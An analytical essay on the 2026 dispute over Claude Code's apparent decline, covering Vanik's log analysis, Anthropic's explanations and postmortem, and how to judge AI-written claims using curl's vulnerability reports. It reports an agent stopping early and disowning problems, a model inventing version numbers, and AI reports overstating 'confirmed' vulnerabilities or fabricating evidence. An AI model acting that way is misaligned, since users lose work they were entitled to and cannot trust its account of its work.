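The data in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) came from her collaborator Ben Vanik's own work. He had Claude analyse 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April, which contained 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning. Some readers rejected the analysis because a model had written it, but most of its figures are counts that anyone with the logs could repeat.

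| | 30 Jan – 12 Feb | 13 Feb – 7 Mar | 8 – 23 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| All research steps per change | 8.7 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Edits to files not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These are large differences. The broader count of research fell almost as much as the count of file reads, so a switch from reading files to searching them is unlikely to explain the drop.

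The weekly figures are less clear-cut, because the biggest fall in reads per edit came while Vanik was still happy with the tool. The ratio was 21.8 in the last days of January, 6.3 in the first full week of February and 5.2 the week after, mostly within what the report calls the good period. It then fell to 2.8 in the week of 16 February and stayed between 1.6 and 3.2. The early fall suggests that the ratio depends a great deal on what he was working on. He had lost most of his January logs, so nobody can say what a normal month looked like.

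### What the report inferred

The report's explanation was that Claude had begun to reason less and that Anthropic had hidden the evidence. On 5 March, Claude Code began omitting reasoning text from Vanik's logs, and from 12 March the logs contained none. The analysis used the signature, a coded field stored with each reasoning block, to estimate the length of the missing text. In the 7,146 blocks that still had their text, signature length and text length had a correlation of 0.971.

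On this estimate, the typical block was about 2,200 characters long up to 8 February, 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March. It was about 600 after 12 March, when all the text was hidden. So by the report's own figures, reasoning became shorter before Anthropic hid it and no shorter afterwards. That counts against the report's opening statement that the hiding "correlates precisely" with the loss of quality.

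The report also suggested that Anthropic was rationing reasoning at busy times. Before 8 March, the typical signature was 2.6 times as long in the best hour of the day as in the worst, and afterwards the ratio was 8.8. But the higher ratio depends on one hour of the night with only 13 blocks. Without that hour and another with 50 blocks, the ratio is 2.6 again.

### The script that fired 173 times

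The figure the press repeated most came from a script Vanik had written. Whenever Claude Code was about to stop, the script searched its last message for phrases such as "should I continue" and "known limitation", and made Claude Code continue if it found one. The script did this 173 times in the 17 days from 8 March and, according to the report, had never done so before then.

The zero is not an observation, because the script was probably not running during the good period. Vanik built it because the behaviour had started to annoy him, and he added each phrase after a particular incident. The report doesn't give an installation date, but it describes the script as unnecessary during the good period. The behaviour was also not new, since another table in the report lists six occasions before 8 March when he had to correct the tool for disowning a problem, which is one of the things the script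 looks for.

Vanik still had the saved sessions from February, so he could easily have made a fair comparison by searching them for the same phrases and dividing each count by the number of times the tool stopped in that period. He would also have needed to read a sample of the matches, because the script flags "pre-existing" even when a fault really did exist beforehand. The count of 173 is uncertain too, since the report's daily figures add up to 176 and its categories to 149.

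### Whether the work had changed

Claw Times quoted Laurenzo as saying the data came from a "very consistent, high complexity work environment", but an appendix to her report contradicts this. In February, Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a compiler project. Encouraged by the results, he ran five to ten or more at a time across ten projects in early March.

The table of unread files shows how much the volume of work grew. If 72 edits were 6.2% of the total in the first period, the total was about 1,160, or 83 a day. The same calculation gives about 620 edits a day in the second period and 930 in the third. The comparison's baseline is therefore two weeks of much lighter use.

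Several of the measurements could have changed for this reason alone. New projects contain fewer files to read. By March, 26% of requests came from subagents, which the main agent starts for jobs such as research. If only a subagent had read a file, an edit to that file may have counted as an edit to an unread file. Vanik also went back to supervising single sessions after 8 March, which gave him more chances to interrupt.

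But the extra sessions can't explain everything. Reads per edit had already dropped to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, before he scaled up, and they stayed low in late March, after he scaled down. This is the strongest part of the report. Something probably changed in mid-February, though it could have been the tool or the stage the projects had reached.

According to the appendix, Vanik typed about as many prompts in March as in February, while requests to the model rose 80-fold, from 1,498 to 119,341, and their estimated cost rose from $345 to $42,121. This is the appendix's most dramatic claim and its weakest. The report attributes part of the increase to more sessions and most of the rest to wasted work. But the other tables imply about 16,000 tool calls in the first two weeks alone, more than ten for every request recorded in all of February. In March there were only one or two per request.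 The February count is almost certainly incomplete, so the 80-fold rise can't be trusted.

### Cherny's replies

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, answered on 6 April on GitHub and, as bcherny, on the forum Hacker News. He said that hiding the reasoning changed only the display, not the reasoning itself or the amount allowed. Hiding it saved time because the software no longer had to summarise it for users. Users could turn the summaries back on, and anyone analysing saved sessions might mistake missing text for missing reasoning.

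Cherny then named two changes that could have shortened reasoning, and offered both as explanations for the drop that the report had found by late February. On 9 February, when the model Opus 4.6 launched, Claude Code switched to "adaptive thinking", in which the model sets how long it reasons on each turn. On 3 March, the default effort setting went from high to medium. The March change came too late to have caused the drop. Adaptive thinking came early enough, but it arrived together with a new model. The report's tables don't break sessions down by model, so readers can't use the logs to separate the effect of adaptive thinking from that of Opus 4.6.

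People also disagreed about whether Anthropic had told users of the new default. Cherny said that a dialog in the product had announced it, and a spokesperson said it was in the changelog, according to Fortune (2026). One programmer replied to Cherny that he had noticed the change only when the quality of the output "nosedived", and that he lost about a day's work as a result. All three statements can be true, because users can dismiss a dialog without reading it.

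Laurenzo and Vanik's more serious objection was that they weren't using the default. Laurenzo wrote on GitHub that no combination of effort settings had made a difference in their tests. In the discussion under Cherny's post, Vanik said he had seen the problem with maximum effort on and adaptive thinking off. If so, neither of Cherny's two changes explains his logs. But Vanik didn't say when he had chosen these settings, and another user claimed that subagents ignored the effort setting. Vanik also asserted in that comment that Anthropic had been running reasoning at about a tenth of its former depth, though the estimate in his own report was about a quarter.

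Cherny asked people to send him examples, and one user submitted five sessions. Every request in them was set to high effort, so the new default was not the cause. The model had produced no reasoning on the turns where it made something up, such as a version number or a list of software packages, while its answers were correct on the turns with deep reasoning. Cherny changed his account, concluding that adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning to some turns. He suggested switching it off while Anthropic investigated.

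This finding is credible because it went against what Cherny had said earlier, and because he could see records that users couldn't. But it rests on five sessions from one person, who had picked them because they went wrong, and Cherny didn't say how many turns had gone fine without reasoning. One user said the workaround made a huge difference, while the person who had sent the five sessions tried it and got similarly poor results.

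By then Anthropic had closed the GitHub issue. VibeCodeHQ reports that Cherny also said he knew of no internal changes that could have caused the decline. He may well have been sincere, but Anthropic later admitted to a bug that had been in the product since 26 March.

### Anthropic's report of 23 April

Anthropic gave the dates of each of the three changes and explained what had gone wrong.

**Lower default effort, 4 March to 7 April.** At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests showed that medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster on most tasks, so the company made medium the default. Its report dates this change a day later than Cherny did. When users complained, the company made the setting easier to see, but most users stayed on medium. It eventually made high effort the default again, and gave the newer Opus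 4.7 an even higher default.

**Discarded reasoning, 26 March to 10 April.** Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back to it with each new request, so that it can see why it made its previous edits. Anthropic's servers also cache a processed copy of a recent conversation, which makes the next request cheaper. After a session had been idle for more than an hour, this copy had expired, so Anthropic decided to save the user money by dropping old reasoning once, when the session resumed. A bug made the software drop it on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and became forgetful and repetitive. The repeated deletions also made the cache useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users hit their usage limits so quickly.

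**A length limit, 16 to 20 April.** Opus 4.7 is wordy, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested the line for several weeks and found no harm. During the investigation, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic did not name the evaluation or give its margin of error.

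Anthropic had begun looking into complaints in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its own staff's use of Claude Code reproduced the problems. Anthropic said the second fault was hard to reproduce because it happened only in sessions that had been left idle, and many staff used a different build from the public one. It added that an internal experiment with message queues made the fault harder to reproduce, and that a separate change to how the program displays reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even in public builds. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test, and finding the cause took more than a week. Afterwards, Anthropic had two of its models review the same code along with the surrounding code, and Opus 4.7 found the bug while Opus 4.6 did not.

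### Comparing the dates with the claims

A cause has to come before its effect and has to reach the person who reports it. The table applies this to each explanation.

| Change | Dates | Could explain | Cannot explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 with adaptive thinking | From 9 February | Fewer reads per edit from mid-February; turns without reasoning | The fall from 21.8 to 6.3 the week before |
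| Medium default effort | 4 March – 7 April | Complaints in March from people on the default | The February drop; sessions at maximum effort |
| Hidden reasoning text | Phased in 5 – 12 March | Reasoning missing from the logs | Shorter reasoning in February |
| More parallel sessions | From early March | More requests, more script triggers | The February drop |
| Discarded reasoning | 26 March – 10 April | Forgetfulness and fast-draining limits in that period | Anything seen on 8 March |
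| Length limit | 16 – 20 April | Worse code in those five days | Anything in Laurenzo's report |

Vanik's logs end on 1 April, so they overlap with the discarded-reasoning bug for only a week. His count of script triggers ends on 25 March, the day before the bug began. The length limit came two weeks after Laurenzo filed her report. The third confirmed cause, the lower default effort, would not have affected the main sessions of someone who had set effort to maximum. If Vanik described his settings correctly, none of the three causes explains the most detailed complaint in the dispute.

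Adaptive thinking is still a possible cause of the February drop, but the 23 April report does not mention it. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a timeline by a developer of coding tools, guesses that the turns without reasoning may have been another symptom of the discarded-reasoning bug, since the two could look the same from outside. That is possible for sessions after 26 March. But as Anthropic and Cherny describe them, the faults were different, because the bug deleted old reasoning, while in the turns without reasoning the model produced no new reasoning.

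The same timeline shows how an official explanation can replace a better one. In April, a user, Sean Swanson, analysed 119,866 requests and found that around 6 March Claude Code had begun keeping most cached conversations for five minutes instead of an hour. An Anthropic employee confirmed that this was deliberate. After Anthropic's report appeared, Agent Hypervisor withdrew its account of the change and attributed the cache trouble to the discarded-reasoning bug. But that bug was introduced on 26 March, so it can't have caused a change that began around 6 March. The bug and the shorter cache time may both have affected users whose limits ran out too fast.

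In the same months, version 2.1.75 of Claude Code also gave Opus 4.6 a million-token context window by default on several plans, according to Anthropic's changelog. This allows much longer sessions, and some users said that quality fell in long sessions. InfoQ notes another complaint, which the April report does not address, that Claude Code was handing subagent work to Haiku, a cheaper model. A quarter of Vanik's March requests came from subagents, so it would be useful to know which model answered them.

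### What the episode settled

In its account, Anthropic confirmed that Claude Code had got worse for many people, and that they had noticed before the company could measure it. Anthropic had strong reasons not to admit this, and its account includes dates, version numbers and the wording of the length limit, some of which outsiders can check. Unlike the server faults of August 2025, these faults were in the harness and its settings, so a test that sent questions straight to the model through the API would probably have missed them.

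Some claims on each side also proved wrong or unsupported. Users had not imagined the decline, and higher effort would not have fully fixed it, because the software would still have discarded reasoning. On the other side, no evidence supports the claim that Claude Code never tried to quit early before 8 March, and the claim that quality fell because Anthropic hid the reasoning conflicts with the report's own estimates.

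Outsiders still have only Anthropic's word that the API was unaffected, that the company never degrades its models on purpose, and that hiding the reasoning did not reduce it. They also can't tell whether the list of three changes is complete. Anthropic has not said what share of sessions the discarded-reasoning bug affected, so outsiders don't know whether it was the main cause of the April complaints or a minor one. Anthropic's timing didn't help its credibility. The chief technology officer of a consultancy pointed out to LeadDev that the explanation came about seven weeks after the first change and only days after the last fix.

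### A replay that could have separated the explanations

Vanik had most of what he needed for a controlled test. Programmers keep past versions of their code, so he could have restored his projects to their early February versions, given Claude Code the same opening requests again in March, and compared the results with his saved sessions.

He would have had to choose the tasks by date, such as the first request of every session between 2 and 12 February, rather than by how well they had gone. He would also have had to stop the comparison where he first stepped in to steer the original session, because he couldn't repeat his side of a conversation that had gone differently. A program could count the edits to unread files, and the projects' own tests could show whether the code worked.

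With the tasks fixed, he could change one condition at a time.

| Comparison | What a difference would point to |
|---|---|
| February's tasks in March, against the February logs | A change in the tool; without a difference, the work had changed |
| Default effort and maximum effort | The lower default |
| Adaptive thinking on and off | The model's own choice of how long to reason |
| Reasoning text hidden and shown | An effect of hiding it, contrary to Cherny's statement |
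| February's version of Claude Code and the current one, with the same settings | The software on the user's computer |
| Subscription and API, with the same version and settings | A limit on subscriptions |
| A session run straight through and one resumed after more than an hour | The discarded-reasoning bug |
| One session and ten at once | Parallel work |

The first comparison would have been the most valuable, because it would have addressed the biggest gap in the report. If Claude Code had still read six files per edit on February's tasks, the drop would have come from the new projects. If it had read only two, Anthropic could not have attributed the drop to the workload.

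Users tried rougher versions of this. One gave Claude Code almost the same task two weeks apart and got much worse results the second time. Another had kept an old version of Claude Code on one machine and found it no better than the new one. A third used a different harness, which had barely changed since December, and thought the models had still declined. If accurate, the last two reports would be evidence against Anthropic's account, because they suggest that the cause was the model or the servers. But none of these users gave counts, and the third did not say whether he was using a subscription or the API. Somebody asked Vanik whether he had run the same prompts through both the subscription and the API. Only another reader replied, pointing out that Vanik had already applied all the recommended settings.

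A small replay of this kind could detect the sort of collapse Laurenzo described. About 70 tasks would be enough if the share completed correctly fell by 20 percentage points and results changed on 40% of tasks. Finding the bug of 26 March would have taken some luck or a good hunch, because a fresh session never triggers it. Anthropic was better placed to find it, since it could have compared sessions idle for over an hour with other sessions, before and after each release.

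No user could have run enough tasks to detect the effect of the length limit. Vanik would have needed about 3,500 tasks to detect a drop of three percentage points under the same assumptions. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, to keep testing the effect of individual lines, and to have more of its staff use the same build as the public.

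## Why the way something is written is not a test

Vanik's report ends with a note in Claude's name that reads, "Please give me back my ability to think." Claude had written much of the text, and some people who discussed the report online dismissed it for that reason. One called it the most AI-generated thing they had seen all year and stopped reading a fifth of the way through. Another replied "Hello Claude" to a comment in which Vanik defended the report.

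Stylistic dismissal is rejecting a claim or an answer because of its wording, without checking its content. People dismiss claims about models this way when they say "a chatbot wrote this" or "this is hype", and they dismiss a model's own answers this way when they say "that's just its corporate tone".

These remarks may be accurate, but they contain no observation of the disputed behaviour. Claude could have written the same prose about 6,852 real session files or about invented ones. If "hype" means that a company compared scores from two different harnesses, the speaker has a real objection and should state it.

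Suppose the nurse's app answers a dose question with "I understand how important this is. Please speak to your pharmacist." If her colleague dismisses this as corporate tone, he is judging the wording and overlooking the fact in dispute, that the answer states no dose. The app could also give a correct dose in the same tone, and someone who ignores answers that sound corporate would miss it.

### Wording and method in the log report

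Readers raised several objections to Vanik's report, and the useful ones were about how he had reached his numbers.

| Objection | Concerns | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| It reads as if a chatbot wrote it | Wording | No fact about Claude Code |
| Its title is jargon | Wording | A plainer title |
| A model that is bad at complex work analysed its own logs | Method | A recount that doesn't rely on that model |
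| Claude may have made up the numbers instead of running a program | Method | The program and the raw files |
| The symptoms began before Anthropic hid the reasoning | Method | The dates in the report itself |

One reader compared the analysis to checking a broken calculator with the same calculator. That is a good reason to recheck the counts, since Vanik's complaint was about hasty work and unsupported statements, but not to assume they are wrong. A model that edits files without reading them can still write a short program to count edits, and the program will count correctly if its rule is right.

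Somebody with the logs could quickly recheck this by drawing 100 edits at random from each period and looking for an earlier read of the same file. If the report's figures are right, about 6 of the early edits and 34 of the March edits would have no earlier read. The 95% confidence intervals would be about 3% to 12% for the early period and 25% to 44% for March. These don't overlap, so even this small sample could confirm the rise.

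Some of the report's numbers fail a recheck. For example, its count of script triggers doesn't match its own subtotals. Anyone can find that error by adding up the subtotals, no matter who wrote the report. The objection about dates was also correct, and the reader who raised it needed only the report's timeline.

### Believing something because it looks thorough

The opposite mistake is to believe a claim because the writing is polished or the analysis looks large. One of Vanik's defenders argued that anyone who had investigated so methodically must know how to use the tool. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* said the criticism "isn't unfounded", citing the number of sessions, tool calls and reasoning blocks. Anthropic later confirmed that Claude Code had got worse, but a large number of tool calls doesn't show that anyone counted them correctly or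 compared like with like.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a free program for transferring data, lost time to a much worse case. In May 2025, somebody reported a security flaw in how curl handles HTTP/3, a protocol for loading web pages. The report included a demonstration of the attack, details of the test machine and output from a debugger, a tool that shows what a program is doing when it crashes. According to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), the function that the report blamed did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on the report. Searching curl's source code for the function's name would have shown in seconds that it wasn't there.

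Confident wording can mislead in the same way. In May 2026, Stenberg received an analysis of curl by Mythos, an Anthropic model, that listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes him as finding the word "confirmed" a little amusing, because the AI itself had done the confirming. Curl's team reviewed the five findings and judged only one to be a vulnerability, and a minor one. Three of the others were limitations that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug, according to @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開 性能をどう評価？* (2026).

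### When style is evidence

Style does sometimes carry information. It counts against a claim if it is more common among false claims than among true ones, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

> odds after = odds before × (share of true claims in that style / share of false claims in that style)

The odds are the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 30% chance means odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43.

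Suppose that 30% of the complaints about chatbots on some forum hold up when people test them. Of those, 20% read as if a chatbot wrote them, compared with 40% of the rest. Out of 100 complaints, then, 6 true ones and 28 false ones read that way, so the style lowers the chance that a complaint is true from 30% to 18%. That is a reason for more doubt, but nearly one in five such complaints is still true.

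People who judge a claim by its style rarely know what share of true claims, or of false ones, are written that way. They remember the absurd posts that a chatbot wrote but are less likely to remember true ones in the same style, partly because they stopped reading posts like that.

Now suppose somebody tests the complaint and gets a result that is 50 times as likely if the complaint is true as if it is false. The table shows the chance that the complaint is true, with and without taking style into account. The last row instead assumes a result that is 50 times as likely if the complaint is false as if it is true.

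| | Ignoring style | Counting style |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 30% | 18% |
| After a result in its favour | 96% | 91% |
| After a result against it | 0.9% | 0.4% |

Style makes a difference of 12 percentage points before the test, and either about four points or less than one afterwards. People who have the test result wouldn't need to argue about the prose.

### Argument and authority

A reader who can examine the evidence behind a claim may be able to ignore its style entirely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, makes the same point about expertise in his essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). In one of his examples, a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising statement about rocks without giving reasons, and a listener sensibly believes the geologist. In another, two speakers the listener has never heard of make surprising statements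 about physics, and the listener sensibly believes the one who gives a detailed argument with references over the one who gives a feeble argument.

Yudkowsky then asks what happens when the listener knows both the argument and who is making it. The truth of a claim affects which arguments are available for it, and the arguments affect what experts believe. Somebody who already knows the arguments therefore learns little more from hearing that an expert accepts them:

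> P(true | argument and authority) ≈ P(true | argument)

In probability terms, the argument "screens off" the authority, but somebody who knows only the expert's opinion can still learn a lot from the argument. Yudkowsky adds that nobody can stop relying on authority completely, because a good expert is more likely to know about evidence that the argument leaves out.

Most of this also applies to style. If a reader has the logs, the counting rule and a correct count, it doesn't matter whether a person or a model wrote the summary. An expert's endorsement can still be a sign of evidence the reader hasn't seen, but the quality of the prose seldom is.

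The principle applies only to evidence that somebody has checked. The fake HTTP/3 report appeared to contain a complete argument, with a demonstration and debugger output. But its premises were made up, so reading it screened off nothing. Somebody first had to look for the function or run the demonstration.

Most readers of Vanik's report could check his tables against each other and against the dates, but they didn't have his logs. So it still mattered to them that a model had compiled the tables, since models sometimes invent figures. They also couldn't see which other counts he or Claude had tried and left out, though that is a risk with human analysts too.

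### The curl reports

curl is a good place to find out how well style works as a filter, because its maintainers check each security report against the code. They learn which claims were true, and Stenberg has published the rates as the use of AI spread.

Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 5% of the reports submitted that year, as of early July, described a real vulnerability, down from about one in six before AI tools became common. About 20% of all submissions were "AI slop", his term for worthless reports generated with AI. He learned to recognise them by their opening apologies, politeness, perfect English, capitalised titles, lists of three bullet points and length.

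Those figures don't show whether the style was a good reason to reject a report, because they don't show how many genuine reports shared it. Suppose that of 100 submissions, 5 are genuine, 20 are slop that reads like AI, and the other 75 are bad but don't read like AI. If none of the genuine reports reads like AI, the style picks out only bad reports. But if one of the five does, then 1 of the 21 reports in that style is genuine (4.8%), compared with 4 of the other 79 (5.1%). The style would then be practically useless as a filter, even though a fifth of the submissions were slop.

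AI was already finding real problems in curl that year. Stenberg (2025) reports in *Daniel's week October 17, 2025* that two companies' AI tools had listed 809 possible issues, and that the team fixed about 15% of them. That share includes ordinary bugs, so it isn't comparable with the 5%. But the team would have missed about 120 real problems if it had thrown out everything that came from an AI.

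In 2026, the confirmation rate recovered while the use of AI kept growing. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) put confirmed vulnerabilities at 15% to 16% of reports, as high as in 2024 or slightly higher, and almost every report now showed signs of AI. By October, according to *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), the project had received hundreds of reports within a few months, and "every single one had AI involved to some extent".

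A trait that nearly all vulnerability reports share can't separate the genuine ones from the worthless ones. If 98% of each kind read like AI, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, so reading like AI doesn't change the odds that a report is genuine. A maintainer who rejected reports for sounding like AI would reject almost all the reports of real vulnerabilities.

Stenberg infers AI use mostly from wording, length and detail, and reporters rarely name their tools, so he may be wrong about some reports. This hardly affects the argument, because if only 90% of each group carried the sign, the ratio between the two shares would still be 1.

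At about the time the quality of reports improved, curl had stopped paying for them, after offering up to $10,000 for a critical flaw, and had briefly left HackerOne, the platform that handles its reports. Losing the money may have discouraged people who were sending in whatever a chatbot produced. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg gives most of the credit to better tools, because HackerOne had changed almost nothing and many other projects saw the same improvement. Maintainers of more than two dozen projects confirmed the trend when he asked on social media. The poll was informal, but those projects work as a rough comparison group, since curl's decision to stop paying can't explain what happened at Firefox or the Linux kernel.

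#### Forty-five reports in one style

In November 2026, an Anthropic service that scans free software for flaws sent the curl team 45 reports of security vulnerabilities at once. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the results.

| Verdict of curl's maintainers | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

These reports allow an unusually clean comparison because they all came from one service in one format. Each had a write-up and a way to reproduce the problem, and many had a suggested fix. The "completely wrong" report had the issue backwards, and the maintainers had to understand the code to see that following its advice would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

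A single verdict on the batch would also have been misleading. The reports weren't "AI slop", since 41 of the 45 identified a real problem, but the maintainers accepted only five as vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but classified far too many problems as vulnerabilities. The 11% confirmed isn't directly comparable with the 15% to 16% in April, because the project had since become stricter about what counts as a minor vulnerability.

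Stenberg's slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), describe such reports as "Polished, professional, often wrong about security". He adds on the same slide that they are accurate often enough that the maintainers have to keep reading them.

### What happens when readers know, or guess, that AI wrote something

Researchers can measure the effect of an AI label by giving people identical text and changing only what they say about its author. Altay and Gilardi did this with news headlines in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (2024). Among nearly 5,000 Americans and Britons, the label lowered both belief in the headlines and willingness to share them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. It occurred whether the headlines were true or false, and whether a person or a model had written them, so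 the label was a poor guide to which ones to believe.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which about 1,600 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. The researchers told some of them that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. On average, the messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points. The labels did not significantly change how far people's views moved or how accurate they thought the message was.

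Yudkowsky's principle could explain why the two results differ. A headline gives readers almost nothing to assess, so they rely on the source. When a message includes reasons, they can judge those too. But the studies also differed in topic, labels and questions, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that labels have no effect.

Outside an experiment, readers usually have to guess who wrote a text. In *Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed* (2023), Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman found that people did barely better than chance at telling whether a human or a model had written a short personal profile. These readers took contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, though models produce both. Practice seems to help a great deal. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) recruited five people who often used chatbots for writing, and their majority vote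 misclassified only one of 300 articles.

Detection software has a similarly mixed record. In *GPT Detectors Are Biased against Non-Native English Writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays that people had written for an English-language test. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas found that the best commercial detector almost never mistook human writing for AI writing, or AI writing for human writing. All of these studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so their error rates may not hold for newer models.

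People also hide the signs of AI use once they have a reason to. Stenberg added a question to curl's submission form asking reporters whether they had used AI. It worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting that they had. A rule against AI-written reports would have mainly penalised the people who answered honestly.

Even a perfect detector would establish only who wrote the text. Stenberg says he can generally tell that a report comes from an AI, but he still has to find out whether the flaw it describes is real.

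### The case for not reading

AI has made long, plausible text almost effortless to produce, but people still need time to read it. In 2025, three or four people each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report to curl, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours per report. One report in 20 described a genuine vulnerability, so the team spent 30 to 240 hours for each one it found. Most of them had other jobs, and some had only about three hours a week for curl.

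Better reports haven't reduced the workload. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), in *The pressure*, Stenberg wrote that by May 2026 reports were arriving at more than one a day, twice the 2025 rate, and that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours. His October slides quote an even more lopsided example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of one large application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, which would have cost $128,000 to review at half an hour each.

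People with more to read than they have time for must choose by some quick sign, and style may be the only one visible in the first ten seconds. Choosing by style is sensible when the style is more common among worthless texts and missing a true one would do little harm. The reader who gave up on Vanik's report a fifth of the way through was entitled to stop.

Declining to read something doesn't refute it, so the claim is as likely as it was before, apart from whatever small adjustment the style justifies. Someone who says "A chatbot wrote it, so it's wrong" has drawn a conclusion about Claude Code without looking at any evidence about Claude Code. The author can't count silence as support either, because people who stopped reading haven't agreed with anything.

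A forum reader loses little by skipping a true complaint, but curl's users could be harmed if Stenberg skipped a true report. He argues that ignoring real vulnerabilities because an AI found them would betray those users.

Other quick checks are better evidence of whether a claim is true. A maintainer can check whether the function named in a report exists, or run the demonstration and see whether the program crashes. For a complaint about a chatbot, a reader can look for the full conversation, the date and the number of attempts. Authors can help too. Stenberg says that in a good report, a person first explains the problem briefly and then attaches the long version. If an author saves an hour by letting a model write 300 lines, every reader has to spend an extra hour on the report.

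### Is machine-written text testimony?

Some people object to machine-written text even when they have time to read it. They argue that a person who makes a claim has seen something or thought it through, can answer questions about it, and will lose standing if it proves false. Nobody vouches for a model's output in this way, so in their view readers shouldn't treat it as testimony.

The argument is strong for claims that readers can't check. If the nurse writes that the app refused her three times on Tuesday, her statement is some evidence that it did, because she was there. A chatbot could write the same sentence for somebody who has never opened the app, and then it would be no evidence of what the app did.

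Distrusting a claim because a model wrote it makes little sense when readers can check the claim themselves. A program that finds a crash in curl works no matter who wrote it, and a count of file reads is right or wrong no matter who made it. Critics of this distrust also point out that people often repeat things they haven't examined, from encyclopedias, newspapers and half-remembered studies, and rarely suffer for being wrong. That is a reason to trust a lot of human writing less, but it doesn't make an unsupervised model's word good evidence.

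Even where the argument holds, it doesn't justify judging by style. The nurse could tell a chatbot what happened on Tuesday, ask it to write the post and check every line before publishing it under her name. The post would still be her testimony, even though a chatbot wrote it. Somebody else could invent the same story and type it by hand, with spelling mistakes. To tell the two apart, readers have to ask who observed the event, what they checked and whether they will answer questions.

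Vanik did much of this. He said publicly that he was behind the report, published the script he used to keep Claude Code working, and replied to some of his critics. His account is good evidence that the tool kept stopping early and that this exasperated him, but not of how long the model's hidden reasoning was, because he couldn't see it. Claude's closing plea about its ability to think isn't evidence of that either, because the analysis was based only on the same logs.

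### When the claim is about style

Sometimes the dispute is about how a model writes, as when people complain that it is long-winded, flatters them or overuses stock phrases. The wording of its answers is then the evidence, but one reader's impression of that wording isn't a measurement. The expert testers who thought GPT-4o's tone was slightly off in April 2025 were right, but they had no count to compare with the favourable results from users.

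Stenberg makes a claim of this kind when he says that AI-written reports are always too long, however simple the problem. The 45 reports from November are public, so anyone could count the words in each and compare that count with the number of lines the team changed to fix the problem. If trivial bugs got reports as long as complicated ones did, he is right. Showing that people write shorter reports is harder, because every recent report involved AI. The comparison would have to use reports on similarly difficult problems from before chatbots were common.

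Counting flattery or stock phrases requires the same written rule and blind labelling as counting refusals. If a judge model does the labelling, its bias toward certain writing styles can distort the count.

The nurse can check in the same way whether the corporate tone that annoys her is related to refusals. Suppose that 30 of her 40 answers contain a stock phrase such as "I understand your concern", and that 10 of those 30 give no dose. If 3 of the other 10 also give no dose, the refusal rates are 33% with the phrase and 30% without it, so the phrase is almost no help in identifying refusals. If all 13 refusals contained the phrase, she could search for it to find likely refusals in a long chat history, but she would still have to open each answer to see whether it gave a dose.

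## When good measurement does not settle the dispute

Suppose the nurse and her colleague measure correctly and find that the share of answers without a dose rose by 25 percentage points. The colleague accepts the figure but still thinks the app has improved, because he would rather it sent people to a pharmacist. Asking the app more dose questions won't resolve their disagreement, since they no longer disagree about the count.

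To find out why a dispute continues despite good data, it helps to show both sides the same small set of answers and results and ask where they start to disagree.

| What they still disagree about | Likely cause | What could still be tested |
|---|---|---|
| How to label the same answers | They define the behaviour differently | Each definition, on the same answers |
| The total, although they agree on what happened in each case | The rule for counting awkward cases | The total under each rule, and new runs without the awkward cases |
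| What the result says about intention, understanding or experience | The claim goes beyond behaviour | Situations in which the rival readings predict different behaviour |
| Whether the model acts the same way outside the test | The test may change the behaviour | The same task with and without signs of a test |
| What an unseen record would show | The data are private | An outsider's check of the record |
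| Whether the behaviour does people any harm | The claim is about users' lives | A study that follows the users |

### Political slant

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) estimates that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show any sign of political bias. Walla's *ChatGPT מציג עמדות המזוהות עם השמאל ב-80% מהתשובות* (2026) reports that a June 2026 Washington Post study found that ChatGPT presented positions associated with the left in 80% of its answers.

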